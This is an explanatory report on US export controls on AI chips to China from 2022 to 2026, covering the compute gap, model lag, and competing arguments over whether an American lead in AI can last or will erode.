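# Lasting gaps between states in AI chips and models: whether they can hold and what they would lead to

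## The AI gap between states and the controls meant to keep it

The AI gap between states is the difference in computing hardware and model quality that separates the United States and its allies from China. AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. The American side has far more of the best ones, but its lead in models is smaller. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to preserve both leads with export controls, which require government permission before an item or service goes to a foreign buyer or user. China has responded with a large effort to make its own chips, and lately with its own limits on buying American ones.

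### Making an AI chip

Work on a chip starts with design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD, both American, lay out tens of billions of transistors using specialist software, mostly from American firms. China has capable designers too. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) notes that some other large Chinese technology companies are developing their own, partly to avoid depending on Huawei, a competitor.

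A factory then has to print the design on a disc of silicon. In this step, called lithography, a machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and the pattern determines where the factory will remove or add material. Shorter wavelengths of light allow finer patterns. Immersion DUV machines, the older kind, send deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometers through a film of water. The newest chips need EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometers. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines, and it shares the market for immersion DUV with Nikon of Japan.

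Lithography is one part of fabrication, which runs to hundreds of steps of etching, coating, implanting and inspection. American and Japanese companies supply most of the machines for those steps. TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, fabricates Nvidia's processors. Its main Chinese counterpart is SMIC, which made the 7-nanometer processor in a phone that Huawei brought out in 2023. (The figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing; smaller means newer.)

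An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from waiting. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. In the last step, packaging, a plant mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a common base with dense wiring between them. TSMC also does most of Nvidia's packaging.

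Every step in the chip supply chain is necessary, so a government that controls one step can stop production. The steps that the fewest companies can perform are in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the other four are American allies or close partners. If the United States refused China only the finished chips, China could still buy the machines to make its own, so the controls have covered machines from the beginning. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, the US government also claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The controls still depend on other governments, since a Dutch or Japanese government that disagreed could let its own companies go on selling.

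### Compute gap and model lag

Two numbers describe the distance between the sides. The compute gap is the ratio between the two sides' compute, meaning the total computing power each has for training and running AI models. If one side has ten times as much as the other, the gap is 10 to 1. Model lag is how many months later one side's best models reach the same level of ability as the other's. If an American model reaches a certain level in March and a Chinese model reaches it in September, the lag is six months.

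People often treat the two as the same thing, and they can move apart a long way. Some illustrative arithmetic shows how. Suppose the leader's models improve as though the compute behind them grew tenfold each year, partly because the leader buys more chips and partly because better methods get more out of each one. Suppose the follower knows the same methods and has a tenth of the compute. The follower can then train today what the leader trained a year ago, so a gap of 10 to 1 means a lag of twelve months. More generally, if *R* is the compute gap and *g* the yearly growth factor, the lag in months is

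12 × ln *R* / ln *g*.

The formula assumes that both sides put the same share of their chips into their best model. If the follower puts in three times the leader's share, the leader's compute advantage for that model drops from 10 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, and the lag drops to about six months, even though the total compute gap is still 10 to 1. The follower can cut the lag further by copying, for instance through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Slower progress lengthens the lag. With threefold growth a year instead of tenfold, the same 10 to 1 gap gives a lag of about two years.

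So a country with a tenth of the chips can still have models that are only months behind. But compute also limits how many copies of a model the country can run at once, whether for paying users or for research. If its chips and software are as efficient as the other side's, it can do about a tenth of that work, however good its best model is. Export controls affect the compute gap directly, and affect model lag only through that gap. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed, and a wide compute gap is weak evidence that they have held back China's models.

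### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The first Trump administration had already used the chip supply chain against a single company in 2019, when it cut Huawei off from American technology, including semiconductors, because it feared the company would build the world's 5G telephone networks. Sullivan (2022) set out the premise of the wider policy in a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. Sullivan said the United States had previously taken a "sliding scale" approach, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Sullivan also concluded from that year's sanctions on Russia that controls could be more than preventive and could wear down an adversary's capabilities over time.

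**October 2022.** Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first rules. Under these rules, described in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed a license to send China advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers, or equipment for factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers and below or memory chips past similar thresholds. BIS would by default deny licenses for Chinese-owned factories and would judge foreign-owned plants in China case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a license to help such factories. The stated aim was to keep the chips out of military planning, surveillance that violates human rights, and weapons systems, including weapons of mass destruction.

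The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it combined high performance with fast links to other chips, and Nvidia had responded with versions for China that kept the performance and slowed the links. In October 2023, BIS dropped the test of link speed. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a chip now needed a license if it passed either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which stopped makers from avoiding the rule by splitting a powerful processor into smaller ones. BIS also required licenses for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide and extended the chip controls to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS said the changes were meant to close loopholes and make the 2022 controls last.

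In December 2024, the Biden administration's last big package on chipmaking targeted the parts of the supply chain that China would need to replace imports. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also lists 140 additions to the Entity List, the register of foreign organizations that American exporters may not supply without a license. BIS claimed authority over certain foreign-made tools if they contained any American integrated circuit.

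The controls depended on allies. According to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), Japan and the Netherlands got exemptions from the rules on tools, and Washington expected matching controls from both in return. The Columbian reported ASML's warning that its sales of immersion DUV machines to particular Chinese plants could suffer if the Dutch government agreed with the American assessment. BIS had also broadened its stated aims. In 2022 it had spoken mainly of what the Chinese military might do with chips. Its two stated objectives were now to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a Chinese semiconductor industry.

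**January to May 2025.** A week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the system to most of the world with the AI Diffusion Rule. As BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes it, close allies could keep buying chips freely. Most other countries would each have an allocation. Licenses would be easy to get below that limit and subject to a policy of denial above it. An approved cloud company from an allied country could build data centers abroad if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries and put no more than 7% in any other single country. The rule also covered, for the first time, the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models, those trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download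 and run, stayed exempt. Sullivan said the aim was to keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI elsewhere.

Companies never had to comply. On May 13, two days before the requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. On the same day, BIS warned companies of the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models.

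**The H20, April to August 2025.** After the 2023 rules, Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip for China that stayed within the limits. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license for the H20 too, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and orders it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). The same restriction applied to AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308 (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The government was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports*, 2025).

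By mid-July the government had changed its mind and assured Nvidia that it would grant licenses, Fortune (2025) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal in an interview covered by NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks*, saying that the United States should sell China enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack." No earlier rule had included this aim. Beijing then cited security in telling Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it.

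**The H200, December 2025 to November 2026.** On December 8, 2025, President Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, and AMD's MI325X, with a 25% fee for the US government, according to JD Supra. His stated reasons were American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the agency's head added that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem."

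The regulation, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, a measure that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits each operation handles; the threshold of 2022 had been 4,800. Sellers have to certify, among other things, that:

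- China will receive no more than half as many units of the product as American customers have;
- exports will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips before they leave for China.

The testing requirement also gives the government a way to collect its money. Chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States first, where the government charges a 25% import duty on them (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026).

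For months Beijing let in none of the H200 chips that Washington had approved for sale. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licenses, and that each company had to keep most of the chips the US allowed it to buy outside mainland China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the shipments had stopped and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that some 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. By then the Chinese government was restricting the flow of American chips at least as tightly as the US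 government was.

The United States tightened its controls again in the same week. A rule in force since November 19, 2026, requires licenses for much remote access, in which customers rent chips in a data center in another country instead of importing them. BIS (2026) stated that the aim was to stop anyone from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

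Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend toward more control, "albeit in fits and starts." That description fits the number of goods, services and countries the rules cover. It fits less well with the limit on what China may buy, which rose more than fourfold in January 2026, or with the aims of the controls. Within four years, Washington has wanted both to keep the largest possible lead, which would mean selling nothing advanced, and to make Chinese developers depend on American chips, which requires selling them good ones.

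### What "lasting" means

A lasting gap here means one that holds for decades, whereas the ban on the H20 held for about three months. New generations of AI chips arrive every year or two, so the gap would have to survive ten or more of them, as well as several changes of government in Washington and a sustained Chinese attempt to build the whole supply chain at home. The officials who wrote the controls may not have been thinking on that scale. The technology writer Timothy B. Lee, whom Brookings quotes, judged that the Diffusion Rule looked "optimized for a world where transformative AI emerges within 3–5 years." Controls could hold a gap for five years, and do all that those officials wanted, without coming close to holding it for thirty.

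There are three main views on whether the gap will last and what it would lead to. The first is that the United States and its allies can keep their lead and that it will grow. The second is that the gap will close, or will matter little if it stays. The third is that a lasting gap is itself dangerous because it makes conflict between the two powers more likely.

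## The case that the lead can be kept and will grow

The case for a lasting American lead combines five claims. More compute makes better models. Export controls can keep China's compute far below America's. AI speeds up AI research, so a lead compounds. The leader can stop rivals from copying its models and methods. And a bloc that starts ahead can outgrow everyone else, until the rest of the world makes up very little of the global economy. Analysts at Washington think tanks have argued mainly for the claims about chips. The claims about compounding come mostly from people in and around the AI companies, and they matter more to whether a gap could last for decades.

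### More compute, better models

OpenAI needed about 25,000 AI chips to train GPT-4 in 2023. By 2030 a single leading model could need millions, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, or doubled about every six months.

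McGuire grants that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and writes that the American edge rests on chips alone. He notes that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argues that a lead in compute also helps a country find more efficient methods, because finding them takes experiments that use compute. This is its answer to the objection that clever methods can make up for missing chips, as DeepSeek's efficient models seemed to show in early 2025. The country with more compute can test more ideas and apply whatever works on more chips. CNAS calls this a self-reinforcing cycle and expects the gap in ability to widen if current technical trends hold.

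Harithas, writing for CSIS, argues that a country's position depends on how many chips it can gather in one place for its best laboratory, whatever its national total. This weakens the case in the short run but strengthens it later. By his estimate, China had enough chips to match the largest American training cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep pace up to 300,000 or 500,000. A mix of smuggled, downgraded and homemade chips would no longer be enough once training a single model took millions. If he is right, the controls can work despite some leaks, as long as they keep China's supply growing more slowly than the number of chips needed to compete.

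### Keeping the compute gap wide

Estimates of the present compute gap differ, partly because they count different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of a little over 6 to 1. Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the ratio at about 9 to 1. CSIS projected a ratio of only 3 to 1 for the end of 2025, but it was counting chips, and the American chips are more powerful.

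McGuire expects the gap to grow because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Even if Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expect, he calculates, its yearly output of computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. The danger he sees is in Washington. Three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply in a year until 2028 or 2029. (Beijing's import limits have since kept most of the H200s out, which McGuire did not expect. He thought that its earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.)

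*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, tests how much the US lead in compute depends on policy by comparing two scenarios. In one, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. The figures are ratios of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms.

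| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement matters a lot at first. By 2030 Chinese chipmaking matters more, and the gap keeps growing only in the scenario where Washington enforces strictly and Chinese factories do badly. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is the most likely outcome.

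Even a compute gap of 17 to 1, though, would leave China's models only a little over a year behind. If models improve as though compute grew tenfold a year, the formula from the previous section gives a lag of about nine months for a gap of 6 to 1, thirteen months for 12 to 1, and fifteen months for 17 to 1. Nearly tripling the gap therefore adds less than half a year. Chips alone would keep the follower about a year behind for as long as the gap held. The case for a lead that grows year after year also depends on the claim that AI speeds up its own development.

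### AI that builds better AI

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, with less human work in each round. Rhodium Group describes it as a spectrum. At one end is the use of AI to write code and tune how chips run, which AI companies have done for years. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, which nobody has reached yet, where models build their successors with no human help.

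In June 2025 this was still mostly a forecast, but the companies now say that it has started. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another of his essays from that year, says that in four years models went from barely managing one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

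Amodei says that self-improvement is starting across the industry, not only at Anthropic. Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, although he offers his account as a reason to slow down. Research also includes choosing experiments and interpreting results, so a model that writes most of the code is not necessarily doing most of the research.

Even if AI is already speeding up the research, that alone does not widen the American lead, because Chinese developers can use AI for research too. If both sides sped up equally, the lag between their models, measured in months, would shrink, because each side would make the same progress in less time. The lead compounds only if the side with more compute or better models speeds up more.

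The lead could plausibly grow because AI researchers are programs that run on chips, so a laboratory with more chips can run more of them and more of the experiments they propose. Parrack tries to quantify this advantage. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Because extra researchers and experiments bring diminishing returns, that might make its research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of the compute ratio, when the two sides' models are equally good. At that rate, the American laboratory would do in a year what takes the Chinese one almost 23 months, so its lead would grow by nearly eleven months every year if nothing leaked.

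Parrack adds that the extra compute would be worth having even if research speed did not depend on it, because the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. If China spent half its compute on research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else.

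### How long the controls would have to work

If a lead compounds, the controls have to hold only until self-improvement takes over, not through thirty years of new chips and new governments. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the crucial period in 2027 and 2028. It calls this period the "intelligence explosion", when AI takes over AI research and progress becomes very fast. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC would still be catching up by then. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 likewise argues that the time to set the terms of the competition is limited. CSIS says planners who think this way expect the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the full range of human mental work, to found a "hundred-year dynasty."

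This also explains how Amodei can ask for slower AI development and tighter controls on China at the same time. His September essay argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement but rules out a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It also asks Washington to seek cooperation with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls." A wider compute gap would give American companies more room to slow down. As Rhodium Group points out, anyone who believes self-improvement is powerful enough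 to need speed limits has a strong reason to want China slowed down too.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Bauschard, an educator who writes about AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop. But he complains that Amodei gives too little support for his claim that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily. A country with better models still needs minerals, factories and engineers to build drones.

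All of this assumes that the follower has to do its own research. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can train on the outputs of American models, steal the trained parameters or learn the methods, and thinks the laboratories are not on track to withstand a state's spies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that is right, part of China's speed depends on American progress, and faster American progress would speed up China too.

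### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The most ambitious part of the case concerns whole economies. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in 2014 for a lead in technology and other areas large enough for complete world domination. People usually imagine a country gaining such a lead by military means. Davidson calls the essay speculative and his conclusions "lightly held".

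Ordinary exponential growth would not increase the leader's share of total output if both sides grew at the same rate, however long it continued. If two blocs produce 60 and 40 units and both grow by 5% a period, after ten periods they produce 98 and 65, and the larger one still has 60% of the total.

Davidson thinks AGI would change the kind of growth, once robots could do physical work as well. At present a country can invest its output in more machines, but it cannot buy more people. If AI and robots do the work, it can invest in more workers too, they produce more output, and that output pays for still more workers. The growth rate itself then rises as the economy gets bigger. He models this with a hyperbolic equation:

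Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here *Y₀* is a bloc's starting output and *t* is the time elapsed. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, *k*, times current output, so the bigger bloc grows faster. With *k* = 0.001, the bloc that starts at 60 grows at first by 6% a period and the one that starts at 40 by 4%. After ten periods the larger bloc's denominator has fallen to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so its output is 60 / 0.4 = 150.

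| Periods elapsed | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

In the equation, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite shortly before period 17. Real output cannot, so the equation can only describe growth until it reaches some limit. Output would also have to double every couple of years, instead of every thirty or so, before one bloc could reach the 99% that Davidson has in mind. He thinks such fast growth is plausible but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

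Under the equation, the smaller bloc takes eight and a third periods to reach 60 units, where the larger bloc started, and then follows the same path with that delay. The delay stays constant, but each period of it corresponds to a growing difference in output. When the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, the follower catches up eight and a third periods later.

Davidson accepts that a lead won by faster growth alone would be temporary. To make it permanent, the leader would have to take something that the follower could not get later. Davidson suggests the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's resources would keep its share after growth had stopped. He leaves open whether a country could take a larger share of those resources than its share of world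 output.

### Davidson's four objections to himself

The equation assumes that each bloc grows on its own, but countries trade. If they trade freely, the trading group as a whole grows faster as it gets larger. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson replies that the United States would then just need more than half of world output to stay ahead. A lead in AI might raise its share that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he reckons that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. More simply, the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

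No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build lithography machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would be very expensive and supposes, for illustration, that output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it, and if output doubled every year, it would soon recover. Threatening to cut off trade might even be enough to win terms that preserved the lead. The illustration works only if both sides lose about equally, which is doubtful for the United States alone but more plausible for a bloc that includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

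The objection he struggles to answer is that countries behind the frontier can copy what others had to invent, which is how Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI has also been easy to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the announcement and one graph made such models much easier for others to reproduce. Robots can be copied too, because any country that buys one can take it apart.

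The leader's own companies would also want to spread the technology. AI supplies mental work, and most of the factories, machines and workers that could use it are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Several American companies compete for that business, so the Germans may keep much of the profit. The robots, which can build more robots, are also in Germany from the start. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid a huge number of profitable sales and shut out other democracies, against the interests of its companies and the values of many of its citizens. Davidson sees two ways the spread might be limited. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the country, or the United States and its allies could act together to outgrow authoritarian states. He thinks the second is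 more likely, and export controls have already begun it to some extent.

His last objection is about precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of the world economy and 51 of them could band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to band together in the first place. Davidson gives several answers and finds two most convincing. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, since no smaller group inside it would have an equally strong cause to rally around. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop any part from breaking away. The route he considers most likely is an alliance, which has no such government, so it has to rely on a shared ideology.

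He tentatively concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. He does not know whether anyone would make that effort or how fast technology would spread after AGI.

### How much a head start is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that Davidson overrates how much copying would help rivals. People leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If one country's AI were making progress at 100 times the normal rate, a rival with only human engineers would still need months or years to copy a product, and by then it would be obsolete. A lead of six months would be like a lead of fifty years today. Leaks would also stop, because AI systems in data centers would hold the important knowledge and no human would be left to bribe or recruit. Kokotajlo concluded that even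 a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that those copying the leader would have AI too. A German company could rent American AI, or use Chinese AI that was a few months behind, and products and ideas would spread faster as everything else sped up. Existing makers of essential machines would also have bargaining power. ASML, for example, could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Davidson conceded that copying might well be too slow to matter if progress were as fast as Kokotajlo imagines.

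They still disagreed about how fast the physical economy would grow. Kokotajlo agreed that if AI software improves in one burst and then levels off, while factories and robots take many years to multiply, the followers will get equally good AI early enough to catch up or nearly so. But he expects factories to multiply too fast for that to happen. Davidson has estimated that after AGI the stock of machines and buildings would double about once a year, although he now thinks faster doubling is more plausible than he did. He finds it hard to say whether the stock could double in under three months so soon after the burst.

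Others doubt that there will be a burst. Rhodium Group names Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, as the leading voice among those who see self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. That view does not depend on Huang's interest in selling chips to China. An earlier Rhodium Group report, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, harshly criticizes the belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage, and describes hubris as that belief's defining feature.

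The faster progress that Amodei reports fits either view. The views differ on what happens to the work that AI still does badly. If AI did half of a research project instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the whole project would go only twice as fast. The speed-up can keep growing only if AI takes over the remaining half as well. If people, experiments or factories still limit the pace, a lead in compute gives a lead of about a year in models, and the controls have to hold for as long as anyone wants to keep that lead.

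## The case that the gap will close or matter little

People make two arguments that the American lead is temporary or matters little. The substitution argument is that export controls push China to build what it can no longer buy, and so lose their effect over time. The diffusion argument is that a country becomes powerful by using a technology throughout its economy, so a few months' lead in the best models brings little advantage. Either could be right without the other. For example, China might never make a competitive AI chip and still use AI more widely than the United States does.

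### How a ban creates its own replacement

In 2021 a Chinese company that wanted AI chips had little reason to buy them from Huawei. Nvidia's were faster, and most AI programmers already knew CUDA, the software platform that runs on them. When the US bans the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, Huawei gets the orders, the money to improve its next chip, and customers whose engineers find the faults in its software and write the missing parts. If the US lifts the ban years later, those customers may not want to switch back.

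Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took this argument to Congress in December 2026. In remarks prepared for two House committees, reported in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he said that restrictions on American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market in which to build up its scale, technologies and standards. He said the United States must not repeat its mistake with 5G and "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China." Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that the nation is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." He also said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Huang therefore accepts a compute gap but wants China to keep buying American chips.

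Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China since the export controls began (Fortune, 2025). He noted that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, and he thought it a mistake not to have them build on American technology. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarized by The Transcript Desk in *Jensen Huang*, he argued that American chip policy risks giving up developers and technical standards as well as sales.

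The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that globally competitive chipmakers need foreign sales to fund research for their next products, because the American market alone is too small. ITIF still supports working with Japan and the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines from China, because "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish."

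A supplier can also threaten a customer only while the customer depends on it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, points out that each use of this leverage gives the excluded country a reason to escape it. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied less than 15% of the chipmaking equipment that Chinese factories bought. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In December 2025, Beijing told factories seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half of their equipment at home.

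Chinese officials tend to object on other grounds. On November 17, 2026, the Commerce Ministry said that Washington's new remote-access rule interfered with normal trade and disrupted global supply chains, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The analysts Tao interviewed come closer to Huang's argument. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that a prolonged halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips. But Xiang Ligang, another telecom analyst, conceded that the gap between the two countries' best models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much.

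### The cost to American suppliers

If controls drain money from American research, the effect should appear in companies that lost Chinese customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American suppliers of Chinese companies on US government restricted lists with similar companies that exported to China but had no listed customers. In the 20 days after a listing, affected suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what the wider market would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million per company and $130 billion across all 156. Over the next three years, their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison group. They also dropped unlisted Chinese customers, probably for fear that these would pass the goods on to listed ones, and found no replacements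 in the United States or allied countries.

CEPA, another Washington think tank, concluded from this study that the controls deprive American companies of the revenue they need to stay ahead. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Capital spending at the affected suppliers did not fall significantly, and Crosignani and colleagues infer that the suppliers' long-term opportunities had not changed much. The financial data also end in 2022, before most of the AI boom.

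In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher compared research spending at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and the two years after each round of controls. He used the companies' calls with investors to identify which ones the controls had affected. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, both affected and unaffected companies raised their research spending by about 30%. After the October 2022 rules, the affected companies raised it by 68% and the others by 27%.

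Losing customers is unlikely to make a company spend more on research. The 2022 rules covered AI chips and the machines that make them, so, as Schumacher points out, they affected the companies that were profiting from the AI boom. We cannot tell from his comparison how much more these companies would have spent on research if their sales to China had been unrestricted, but they clearly did not run short of money for it.

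Nvidia may not even have sold fewer chips overall. In November 2025 the company said its chips for cloud data centers had sold out. When factories in Taiwan limit how many chips Nvidia can make, a chip it cannot sell in China goes to another buyer, most likely an American company. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales reflects this tradeoff, since it requires sellers to certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, EconoTimes reports, although the company's American licenses allowed it to sell more than China would take.

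But shortages end, and a gap meant to last for decades would outlast this one. China accounts for about a quarter of world demand for chips of all kinds. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what American chipmakers would lose if they could sell nothing there, a far wider ban than any so far. In 2024 they sold China $77 billion worth of chips. They spend 17.7% of their revenue on research, so in the model, losing those sales cuts their research spending by about $14 billion out of $56 billion.

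The model assumes that research spending falls in proportion to lost sales, which Schumacher's figures give some reason to doubt. It also divides the lost sales among other suppliers by their existing market shares, so companies in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the European Union gain $62 billion and Chinese companies only $9 billion. The $9 billion figure is too low if the substitution argument is right, because Chinese suppliers would improve once they had the market to themselves. Otherwise, most of the money would go to companies in countries friendly to the United States.

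### The effect on Chinese companies

Research on Chinese companies gives more support to Huang's prediction. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The US government had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18, which let the researchers compare Chinese importers of goods that stayed on the list with importers of goods that came off it. The affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90%, while their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

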